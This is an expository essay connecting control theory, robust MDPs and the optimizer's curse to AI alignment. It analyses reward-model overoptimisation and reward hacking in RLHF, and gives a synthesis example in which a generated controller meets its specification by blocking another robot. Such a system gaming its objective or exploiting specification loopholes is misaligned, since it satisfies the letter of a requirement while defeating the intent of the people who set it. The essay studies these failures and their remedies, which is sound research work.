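Robust designs protect only against the errors the designer has listed. In *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal?* (1997), Lee Keel and Shankar Bhattacharyya examined controllers designed by H-infinity and related methods, and found that tiny changes to the controllers' own coefficients made the loops unstable. One controller, designed to stay stable with a gain 3.5 times too high, became unstable when the gain was about 0.1 per cent too low. The system in that example is hard to control, since no linear controller with fixed coefficients can tolerate gains over a range wider than four to one.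 Even so, a controller that tolerated a gain 3.5 times too high could also have tolerated one up to 12 per cent too low.

P. M. Mäkilä published a critical comment in 1998. Some of this fragility comes from how one writes the controller. If six of its roots coincide at −1, an error of one millionth in the constant term of the expanded polynomial moves each of them by 0.1. Building the same controller as six simple stages in series avoids this. But rewriting a controller can't change its gain margin, so the choice of form doesn't explain the failure at one part in a thousand.

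Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains while running, had a similar crisis. Theorists had proved the standard ones stable, on assumptions that included knowing how many state variables the system has. Around 1980, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed what happens when that assumption is slightly false. In their best-known example, the designer models a system as $\dot y = -y + 2u$. With that model, the feedback $u = -ky$ is stable for any positive $k$, so there seems to be no harm in a rule that raises $k$ whenever errors persist. The real system also has a lag about 15 times faster than its main response, which changes the characteristic polynomial to

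$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458k .$$

The loop is stable only if $31 \times 259 > 229 + 458k$, or $k < 17$. A small constant disturbance keeps some error in the loop indefinitely, so the rule keeps raising $k$ until it passes 17. The stability proofs were valid, but they assumed a system without fast lags, and real systems nearly always have some.

### Whether a good controller must contain a model

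All these failures came from a controller's model being wrong. In the cybernetics paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that a controller needs a model. In their theorem, a system is in state $S$, a regulator takes action $R$, and the outcome $Z$ depends on both. The regulator is successful if it minimises the entropy $H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest successful regulator sets its action by a fixed function of the state, $R = h(S)$, and they called this function a model.

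If $Z = S - R$, the regulator $R = S$ holds the outcome at zero and mirrors the system. But $h$ can also be constant. A heater that is best left on one setting in all weather meets the theorem's conditions while carrying no information about the weather. Low entropy means only that the outcome is predictable, so a thermostat that keeps a bedroom at exactly 50 °C counts as perfect.

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved in 1975 and 1976, is a firmer result from control theory. Suppose a constant heat leak $b$ acts on the reactor, so that $\dot x = x + u + b$. With $u = -2x$, the temperature settles at $x = b$ instead of zero. Adding a term proportional to the accumulated error, $-c\int x\,dt$ with $c > 0$, removes the offset, because the loop can then come to rest only at $x = 0$. An integrator holds its output constant when its input is zero, so it is a small model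 of a constant disturbance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares the principle with Conant and Ashby's theorem and summarizes it this way: perfect regulation against a class of disturbances requires the controller to embed a copy of the dynamics that produce them.

Conant and Ashby's theorem had reached the safety field by February 2021, when John Wentworth published *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* on an alignment forum. He called the 1970 paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. In his repaired version, the regulator has to store a summary of its observations before it learns which of many goals it must serve. A summary good enough for all of them has to preserve the probabilities of the system's states. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later forum post, extended the result to partly random outcomes.

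*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, Google DeepMind, 2024) proves that if an agent keeps making good decisions after any of a large set of changes to its environment, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of that environment. Richens and Everitt called this "a more precise, causal good regulator theorem". The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which leaves out most control problems, including the ones Conant and Ashby had in mind.

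Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, removed that restriction. Their agent receives goals made of up to $n$ steps, and on each goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. To find the probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, one offers the agent a choice. It can aim for $s'$ to follow at most $r$ times in $n$ tries, or more than $r$ times. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so if it switches at around 70 in 100, $P$ is about 0.7. Repeating this for every transition gives a complete model with error

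$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent with goals of 101 steps when $P = ½$. They also proved that the policy of an agent with only one-step goals may contain no information about these probabilities.

In their experiment, the average error for the best-trained agents fell from 0.066 with 10-step goals to 0.031 with 200-step goals. The environment had only 20 states and five actions. The agents planned with explicit models, so the experiment tests whether one can extract a model from behaviour. The claim that agents trained without a model acquire one rests on the theorem, which assumed that agents fully observe their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) has since relaxed this assumption and proved the result for less general agents.

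| Result | What the system must achieve | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby, 1970 | the most predictable outcome, as simply as possible | its action is a function of the state |
| Internal model principle, 1975–76 | complete rejection of a class of lasting disturbances | it contains a copy of the dynamics that generate them |
| Richens and Everitt, 2024 | good decisions after many changes to the environment | its decisions determine an approximate causal model |
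| Richens and colleagues, 2025 | near-best success on many multi-step goals | its policy determines approximate transition probabilities |

None of these theorems follows from another, so the newer ones are not reinventions. Both DeepMind papers cite Conant and Ashby, and cite Wentworth for the objection that the model may be trivial. Safety researchers had therefore taken up the good regulator theorem by 2021 and corrected it in the process.

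Neither paper cites Francis and Wonham, whose internal model principle would have added something. Richens and colleagues concluded that world models become necessary only for agents with several sub-goals over many steps. But a controller that has to hold one temperature forever has a single goal and still needs a model, if only of the disturbance. As of 2025, researchers in this line of work had ignored the principle, which was a small loss.

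*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), which comes from outside the safety field, discusses Conant and Ashby, the internal model principle, Wentworth and the 2025 DeepMind theorem together. It proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. The beliefs may be trivial, and another observer may attribute different ones to the same regulator. This is a weaker sense of "model" than a safety engineer would want, since it doesn't let anyone predict what the environment will do next.

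### Perrier's control theory of alignment

Perrier argues that alignment researchers mostly have empirical findings about particular models, which don't generalise, and lack a shared account of how different safeguards interact. Perrier proposes applying formal control theory across a ten-layer "Alignment Control Stack" that runs from hardware through training and outputs to governance.

The worked example joins the training layer to the output layer. A network's $n$ weights are the state $w_t$, the training update is the control $u_t$, and developers observe a single number $y_t$, such as a toxicity score:

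$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t .$$

Here $\xi_t$ is noise from training on random batches of data, $v_t$ is measurement noise and $c$ is a known vector. Perrier designs an LQG controller for this system and concludes that its two parts interact "with provable minimal expected cost".

Doyle's controller also had minimal expected cost, so this guarantee gives no assurance about margins. Whether the example is actually fragile depends on $n$. With one weight it isn't. Let $k$ be the fraction of the estimated error that the controller removes at each step, and $\ell$ the fraction of each surprise that the filter corrects. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the loop is stable for

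$$0 < m < \frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{\ell},$$

which always allows at least a doubling of the gain.

With two or more weights the design breaks down earlier. The steady-state filter needs a matrix $P$, the uncertainty about the weights, that satisfies

$$\frac{P c\, c^{\top} P}{c^{\top} P c + \sigma_v^2} = \Sigma_\xi ,$$

where $\Sigma_\xi$ is the covariance of the training noise and $\sigma_v^2$ the variance of the measurement noise. The left side has rank one, because one score carries information about one direction in the space of weights. If noise reaches all the weights, the right side has rank $n$, and no such $P$ exists. The controller can hold the toxicity score near its target while the weights drift in every other direction, by an amount that grows with the square root of time.

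The example's objective is also a problem, because the feedback law as printed steers every weight to zero. To aim at a useful network, developers would have to measure the weights relative to a target $w^\star$, which appears in one of Perrier's cost functions. But if they knew $w^\star$, they could load it directly and would have no alignment problem left to solve.

Perrier anticipates the objection that formal objectives invite specification gaming, and replies that every optimisation-based method has this problem and that worst-case methods can allow for it. The first point is fair, but worst-case methods such as H-infinity control need a bound on the error, and nobody has a bound on how far a toxicity score can depart from actual harm.

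Perrier recommends H-infinity and adaptive control and cites a textbook that Doyle co-wrote, but mentions neither Doyle's 1978 counterexample nor Rohrs's. Both would have changed the argument, so both count as ignored here as of 2025, although a single position paper is weak evidence about a whole field. Safety researchers didn't reinvent Doyle's result as reward over-optimisation either, because in reward over-optimisation the objective is wrong, whereas Doyle's objective was the intended one and the model of the system was wrong.

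It is also hard to say what the "state" and "model" of a language model would be. Perrier introduces the filter because the weights are not directly observable when the network is in use. But a company that runs its own network can read every weight exactly, so it doesn't need to estimate them. It lacks the vector $c$, or any other formula that connects the weights to harmful behaviour. When a network writes text, the state is the text so far, which is also fully visible, and the network gives the exact probabilities of the next word. Developers of language models have nearly the opposite problem from Doyle's engineer, who knew the equations but couldn't see the state.

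The older setting applies again when a language model acts as an agent, because the state then includes files, websites and the user's intentions, much of it hidden. Nobody has the equations needed to design an LQG controller for that system, but developers can still measure a margin. Perrier discusses activation steering, in which developers change a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They could scale that vector up and down and record the range over which the network still behaves acceptably.

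## Robust reinforcement learning: planning against an uncertain model

Doyle's engineers chose a controller and then found out how much error it could tolerate. Around 2002, researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations and equipment, worked out how to account for the error while choosing. They did this for Markov decision processes, the model underlying most reinforcement learning.

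### A machine with two speeds

A Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. A system that takes action $a$ in state $s$ collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, whatever happened earlier. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The best total one can expect from each state onwards, $V(s)$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

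$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

Planners usually estimate $P$ from past records and then treat the estimate as exact. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, warned that ignoring the errors in these estimates can seriously degrade performance. He and, working separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, replaced the estimate with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ and planned for its worst member:

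$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

Suppose a factory can run a machine fast, earning 10 an hour, or slow, earning 6. A breakdown ends production for good, and the hourly discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Machines of this type have broken down twice in 40 hours of fast running and 20 times in 1,000 hours of slow running. If a speed earns $r$ an hour and has an hourly breakdown risk of $q$, always running at that speed is worth $V = r + \gamma(1-q)V$, so $V = r/(1-\gamma(1-q))$.

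| Speed | Estimated hourly risk (95 per cent interval) | Value at the estimate | Worst value | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5% (about 1–17%) | 69.0 | 39.5 | 91.7 |
| Slow | 2% (about 1–3%) | 50.8 | 47.2 | 55.0 |

An ordinary planner runs the machine fast, while a robust planner runs it slow. More data could change the robust planner's choice. With 20 breakdowns in 400 hours of running fast, the estimated breakdown rate would still be 5 per cent, but the interval would shrink to about 3–8 per cent. The worst-case value of running fast would then be 58.1, and both planners would choose it.

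Nilim and El Ghaoui's earlier paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), reports that this protection adds "practically no extra computing cost". Iyengar learned of their work while preparing his own and acknowledged that they were the first to show how to compute with sets built from confidence regions. The dates are close enough to call this simultaneous discovery. Others had planned against sets of transition probabilities since 1973, but by Iyengar's account they never explained how to choose the set.

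### Why the set has to be rectangular

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst case separately for each state and action. This is valid only if the set of possible transition probabilities is rectangular, meaning that the true probabilities in one state don't restrict the possible probabilities in another. Iyengar took the term from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. It refers to the rectangle formed by two independent intervals.

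A farmer plants rice and then wheat. The rice succeeds with probability $p$, the unknown chance of wet weather, and the wheat with probability $1-p$, so the expected number of good crops is one whatever $p$ is. Solving the robust equation backwards gives zero, because it uses $p=1$ (certain rain) for the wheat and then $p=0$ (certain drought) for the rice, even though $p$ must be the same for both.

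Planning is much harder when the unknown probabilities in different states are linked. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example in which one unknown probability governs two states. A planner who is sure to start in the second state should always take a particular action there, but one who is equally likely to start in either state should take it only half the time. The best action in a state therefore depends on where the process might have started, which the Bellman equation does not take into account.

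According to *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), Wiesemann and colleagues proved in 2013 that finding the best robust policy for a general uncertainty set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that only rectangular sets work with backward recursion in general, including a looser kind that links the actions within a state but not different states. Planners who use rectangular sets therefore accept some needless caution to get a problem they can solve.

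### Limits instead of worst cases

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* covers a different danger. The probabilities are known, but there is a second quantity, such as pollution or injuries, that has to stay below a limit $d$. The planner solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d ,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward and $J_c$ the expected cost.

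Suppose the machine never breaks down but is noisy at the fast speed, and a local rule allows noise in up to a quarter of its hours on average. The best policy is to run it fast a quarter of the time, earning an average of 7 an hour. A designer can't reliably get this policy by replacing the limit with a fixed penalty for each noisy hour. If the penalty is below 4, the machine always runs fast, and if it is above 4, it always runs slow. At exactly 4, every mixture of the two speeds earns the same, so nothing favors the best legal one.

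In 2019 a group of safety researchers at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, proposed Altman's framework as the standard way to formalise safe exploration, and kept its name. Combining the framework with robustness is difficult. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that just deciding whether any policy stays within the limits for every model in the set is NP-hard, even if the set is rectangular.

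### The optimizer's curse

An optimiser that trusts its estimates has another problem, which arises even if each estimate is unbiased. Let option $i$ have true value $\mu_i$ and estimated value $V_i$, and let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] \;\ge\; \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}] .$$

The first inequality holds because the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, then, the option with the highest estimate is no better than its estimate and usually worse. James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

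Suppose ten options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The chance that all ten estimates are below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{10}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one of them is. The winner's average estimate is therefore

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,dx \approx 1.54 ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The winner looks 1.54 units better than it is. With three options the figure is 0.85, with a hundred 2.51 and with a thousand 3.24. The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some wrong simulation results in their original paper, but this pattern survived.

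Their Bayesian remedy was to start from a prior belief about how good options tend to be and pull each estimate towards it, pulling harder on noisier estimates. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with noise variance 4, and option B has an estimate of 2 with noise variance ¼. The adjusted values are $3 \times \tfrac{1}{1+4} = 0.6$ and $2 \times \tfrac{1}{1+1/4} = 1.6$, so B is the better choice. If the noise were the same for both, the adjustment would lower both estimates without changing the choice.

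The name "optimizer's curse" may have helped the idea spread. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls publishing an overlapping analysis a year after Smith and Winkler, under the title "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". It had three citations in twenty years, and he suspects the title was the reason. Smith and Winkler's version had reached the safety field by 2011, when *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* appeared on the forum LessWrong. That post cites their paper and quotes the standard AI textbook, co-written by Stuart Russell.

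### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed record and can't test policies by running them. It may compare a vast number of policies, many of which take actions that rarely appear in the record. The policies with the noisiest performance estimates are then the most likely to rank highest.

Pessimism means subtracting an uncertainty penalty $u(a)$ from each estimate and choosing the option with the highest $\hat V(a) - u(a)$. Suppose every estimate is within $u(a)$ of the truth. If $\hat a$ is the pessimist's choice and $a^*$ the best option, then

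$$V(\hat a) \ge \hat V(\hat a) - u(\hat a) \ge \hat V(a^*) - u(a^*) \ge V(a^*) - 2u(a^*) .$$

A pessimist, who subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate before choosing, loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best option, $2u(a^*)$. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate, $\hat a$, can lose $u(a^*) + u(\hat a)$, which is very large if $\hat a$ is untried. Pessimism counters the optimizer's curse because an overestimate of an untried option no longer determines the choice, provided the penalty is large enough.

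The penalised estimate is the lowest value in the interval $\hat V(a) \pm u(a)$, so pessimism is a kind of robust planning. Like the Bayesian adjustment, pessimism changes the choice only if uncertainty varies between options. In the example with ten equally noisy options, it would make the forecast less inflated but lead to the same choice.

### The curve of reward over-optimisation

RLHF is subject to the same curse because training searches for outputs that score highly on a fitted reward, usually one fitted with the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first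 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They described the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) .$$

Best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and $d$ is the square root of that, which is 1.18 for ten answers and 2.43 for a thousand. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$.

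The optimizer's curse explains only part of this curve. Suppose true quality and the proxy's error are independent and both normal with variance 1. The answer with the highest proxy score out of ten then has an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average true quality of 1.09. For a thousand answers, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The disappointment (proxy score minus true quality) and the true quality both roughly double. Both grow almost in proportion to $d$, which matches the $\alpha d$ term in the formula but not the $-\beta d^2$ term that eventually makes quality fall.

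A fall requires errors that get worse where optimisation leads. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a simple case. A straight-line model of how outcomes depend on treatment can be arbitrarily accurate on randomly assigned historical treatments, yet the treatment it recommends achieves nothing. Testing the model on fresh historical data wouldn't reveal the problem, because that data contains too few treatments like the recommended one.

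The effect also appears on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model answer school mathematics problems and used a reward model to pick among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent but fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers per problem. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

Their remedy was pessimism, in the form of a penalty on unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, and used its prediction error as the penalty, since a large error suggests an unusual answer. With 512 answers to choose from, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 81.1 per cent. On the harder tasks it rose to 11.0 per cent, but the penalty alone, with no reward model, reached 22.1 per cent. Choosing the most typical answer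 therefore worked better on those tasks than using the reward model at all, so the penalty's success there is weak evidence for the combined method.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Thomas Coste and colleagues, compared three ways to combine the models' scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

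Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three from one robust formula. An imaginary adversary may distort the distribution of scores but pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence. The worst it can do leaves an effective reward of

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] .$$

The formula approaches the average score as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule.

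Suppose eight of ten models give an answer 1 and two give it −1, for an average of 0.6. At $\beta = 1$, the exact formula gives 0.18 and the variance rule gives 0.28. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact formula gives −0.84 and the variance rule gives −2.6, which is lower than any model's score. The variance rule therefore works for mild pessimism but can give absurd results for strong pessimism. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so their paper clarifies what each rule assumes but doesn't show which works best.

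Ensembles have a more basic weakness, which is that their members make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the variance of an average of $J$ judges whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$:

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\big[\,1 + (J-1)\rho\,\big]}{J} .$$

In their tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of reward models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. They also proved that, under suitable assumptions, the score of the highest-scoring of $K$ answers is overstated on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, plus any constant bias, where $v$ bounds the spread of the average reward model's error.

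Five judges together picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and they overrated the answers they picked less. No rule for combining their scores, including taking the lowest score or penalizing variance, clearly beat the plain average. This was a weak test because the model that wrote the answers got only 3 per cent of them right.

### Whether worst-case methods are too cautious

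The two-speed machine example shows why people complain that robust planners are too cautious. The robust planner runs the machine slowly, which gives up 18.2 if the estimates are right and gains 7.7 if the worst case is true.

Planners can instead minimise regret, the gap between what a choice earns and what the best choice would have earned under the same probabilities. The worst-case regret is 91.7 − 47.2 = 44.5 for running the machine slow and 55.0 − 39.5 = 15.5 for running it fast. A planner choosing between the speeds by worst-case regret therefore runs it fast, as the ordinary planner does.

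Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) applied this idea to language models in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose a proxy scores two replies 1 and 0, and its errors add up to at most 2. To maximize the worst-case value, a model should give each reply half the time, regardless of which one the proxy scored higher, because an adversary would mark down whichever reply the model gave more often. To minimize the worst-case regret, the model should give the higher-scored reply 75 per cent of the time.

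They trained a model with half a billion parameters against a proxy and measured how much its quality improved according to a held-out reward model.

| Method | Peak improvement in held-out reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 |
| PPO, a standard method with no robust correction | 1.20 |
| GRPO, another such method | 1.27 |
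| Worst-case regret, best version | 1.43 |

The objection is right about this kind of worst-case training, which did worse than no protection. The evidence for the regret method is weaker. A simpler version of it reached only 1.17, and each peak is the highest of many noisy measurements, so the curse inflates every figure in the table to some degree. Caution does not always reduce performance. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the penalty raised peak accuracy on the mathematics problems as well as final accuracy, from 79.3 to 82.6 per cent. Their penalty fell mainly on unusual answers, whereas the worst-case penalty falls on whichever answer the model prefers, good or bad.

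### Who cites the older work

These RLHF papers draw on some of the older fields more than others. Hahami and colleagues cite textbooks on robust optimisation and robust economics as well as the literature on offline pessimism. Wang and colleagues, two of whom work in operations research departments, cite two decades of research on robust and regret-based decisions. RLHF research has therefore taken up general robust optimisation, partly through researchers who already knew it.

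Neither paper cites Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui, or Smith and Winkler. Omitting the work on robust MDPs is reasonable when a language model is writing a reply. The next state is the text so far plus one more word, so the transitions are certain and only the reward is uncertain. This reasoning doesn't apply to agents that act on websites and files, where the transitions can be uncertain too.

Afrin and Shihab don't cite Smith and Winkler either, although the overstatement they bound is what Smith and Winkler call expected disappointment. They reached it through extreme value statistics, and added the bound and the treatment of judges who share errors. They seem to have partly reinvented an idea that had been on LessWrong for fifteen years and in the AI textbook for longer.

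### Nobody knows the right uncertainty set

Iyengar proposed building the set from confidence regions, as in the machine example. That works if the data come from the situation in which the policy will act. A reward model's worst errors occur on answers unlike those in its training data, and a confidence interval based on that data doesn't cover them. Robust control has the same limitation.

Disagreement between reward models can't fill the gap. If every reward model overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if long answers were that much better. Afrin and Shihab proved from this that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. Detecting one requires an outside measure of quality, and good ones are scarce. Two candidate measures had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Even on mathematics,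 where answers can be checked, 80 pairs of answers gave a guarantee too loose to be useful, and Afrin and Shihab estimated that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

Wang and colleagues set their uncertainty budget by comparing the proxy with a better reward model on pilot prompts. They then increase the budget as the model's KL divergence from its starting point grows, so that the method relies less on the proxy. This is sensible, but a developer has to tune the rate of increase against a trusted measure of quality, and a developer with plenty of trusted measurements could train on them directly.

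Their set is also rectangular, though they don't use the word. It allows the proxy a separate error for each prompt, so they can solve each prompt on its own. Real reward models err more systematically. One that overrates long answers probably does so for most prompts. Researchers on robust MDPs have worked on this problem since at least 2018, when *Robust Markov Decision Process* proposed sets in which a few shared factors drive the errors in all states. Wang and colleagues don't cite that work, but a similar set for rewards could represent a bias toward long answers with a single unknown number.

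## Specifications met in letter but not in intent

A robust planner guards against a wrong model of the world, but a better model doesn't help if the requirement itself has a loophole. Engineers who generate controllers automatically from logical requirements see this problem unusually clearly, because their tools search all possible behaviours and can find a loophole at once, without training.

### Requirements as formulas

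Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli brought it into the study of programs in 1977. A trace is an infinite record of what is true at each moment of one run. On a trace, $\Box p$ ("always $p$") holds if $p$ is true now and at every later moment, and $\Diamond p$ ("eventually $p$") holds if $p$ is true now or at some later moment. Two formulas go a long way:

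$$\Box(r \to \Diamond g), \qquad \Box\Diamond g .$$

Let $r$ mean that someone requests a shared device and $g$ that the system grants access. The first formula then requires a grant at or after every request. The second requires infinitely many grants.

In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes such formulas and a program builds a controller that satisfies them however its environment behaves. Few useful guarantees $G$ can be met in every environment, so the engineer also writes assumptions $A$ about the environment, and the program looks for a controller that satisfies $A \Rightarrow G$ on every trace. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two components may use a shared connection on a chip. Each component that requests access must eventually get it, the two must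 never have access together, and neither may have it while the connection is locked. No arbiter can meet all these requirements if the connection stays locked forever, so the engineer assumes that it is never locked.

Synthesis from arbitrary temporal formulas can take doubly exponential time, so engineers often use a restricted class called GR(1), whose assumptions and guarantees combine rules for single steps with conditions of the form $\Box\Diamond p$. Tools can solve GR(1) specifications in time quadratic in the number of states.

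An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part false. A controller can therefore satisfy $A \Rightarrow G$ by achieving $G$ or by making $A$ false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares the second method to that of a football coach who promises a win if none of his players gets injured, then injures one himself in the last few minutes.

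In one formal example, the environment must make infinitely many requests but may not repeat a request before it has received a grant. The system must grant each request at the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification because it forces the environment to break an assumption. After its first request, the environment breaks one assumption if it asks again and the other if it never does.

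GR(1) tools have a rule that prevents a system from meeting its specification by never granting anything. The system loses if it breaks a single-step guarantee before the environment has broken a single-step assumption. But if the engineer relaxes the guarantee from "at the next step" to "eventually", the system has not definitely failed at any given moment, so it can again meet the specification by never granting anything.

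### A robot that wins by blocking

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example in which two robots share a maze three cells wide and two high.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | goal of robot 1 | passage | goal of robot 2 |
| Lower row | goal and starting cell of robot 2 | passage | goal and starting cell of robot 1 |

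Walls separate the two rows on the left and on the right, so both robots have to change rows in the middle. In each round, robot 2 moves at most one cell, into an empty cell, and then robot 1 does the same. The tool controls robot 1, which has to visit both its goals again and again:

$$G = \Box\Diamond(\text{robot 1 upper left}) \wedge \Box\Diamond(\text{robot 1 lower right}).$$

Robot 1 can't guarantee this if robot 2 is free to park in the middle. The engineer therefore assumes that robot 2 is busy with goals of its own:

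$$A = \Box\Diamond(\text{robot 2 lower left}) \wedge \Box\Diamond(\text{robot 2 upper right}).$$

In the intended solution, the robots take turns. Robot 1 waits at the lower right until robot 2 has gone up, then moves into the lower middle cell. It waits there until robot 2 reaches the upper right, then goes up and across to the upper left. The return trip works the same way.

Slugs, a standard synthesis tool, instead produced a strategy in which robot 1 blocks robot 2. Once robot 2 has gone up, robot 1 drives to the lower left, which is one of robot 2's goals, and stays there forever. If robot 2 doesn't set off at once, robot 1 parks in the middle passage forever. In both cases robot 2 can no longer keep visiting both its goals, so $A$ is false and $A \Rightarrow G$ is true. Robot 1 never reaches the upper left. The tool's model of the maze was exact, so the fault was entirely in the formula.

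Blocking also takes a simpler controller than cooperating. The standard tool's blocking controller has 10 states, while the cooperative one that Majumdar and colleagues generated has 46. When they made blocking impossible by letting robot 2 move two cells at a time and jump over robot 1, the standard tool's controller grew to 35 states and theirs to 50. With 20 rows instead of two, the same change increased the standard tool's controller from 64 states to 3,926. In every maze they tried where blocking was possible, the standard tool generated a controller that blocked.

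### Leaving the other robot a way through

Majumdar and colleagues added a second requirement, which they call non-conflictingness. At every point in every run, robot 2 must still have some way to continue that meets its assumptions. Robot 1 may delay robot 2 but must never make its task impossible.

No trace property can express the requirement that a controller always leave robot 2 a way through. A trace property is a test applied to each run separately, and a controller passes if all its runs do. A blocker violates the requirement by parking in the lower middle cell for good while robot 2 is in the upper row. For any run of the blocker, there is a second controller that stands still as long as robot 2 repeats its moves from that run, and cooperates as soon as robot 2 does anything else. The second controller always leaves robot 2 a way through, so the test has to accept that run. This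 is true of every run of the blocker, so the test has to accept the blocker too.

The two controllers differ in what robot 2 could have done. Expressing that difference requires a logic that refers to alternative futures. In such a logic, the formula $\mathsf{AG\,EF}\,p$ holds if, at every moment of every possible run, some continuation reaches $p$. For the maze, $p$ has to stand for each of robot 2's goals in turn.

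The extra requirement adds little computation. A GR(1) tool runs nested loops to find the states from which robot 1 can win, and each loop enlarges or shrinks a set of states until the set stops changing. The standard method has three loops and the new one has four. With $d$ alternating loops and $n$ states, the work grows as $n^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$, which is $n^2$ for both methods. The standard method gives the same rank to states from which robot 1 can force its way to a goal and states from which it can only keep robot 2 from reaching one. The fourth loop separates them by admitting a state only if some path leads from it to robot 1's own goal.

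In the maze with 20 rows, the standard tool took 21 seconds and the new one took 201, even though the bound on growth is the same for both. That shared bound applies only to methods that handle whole sets of states at once. If a program lists states one by one, the new requirement is slower to handle in theory too.

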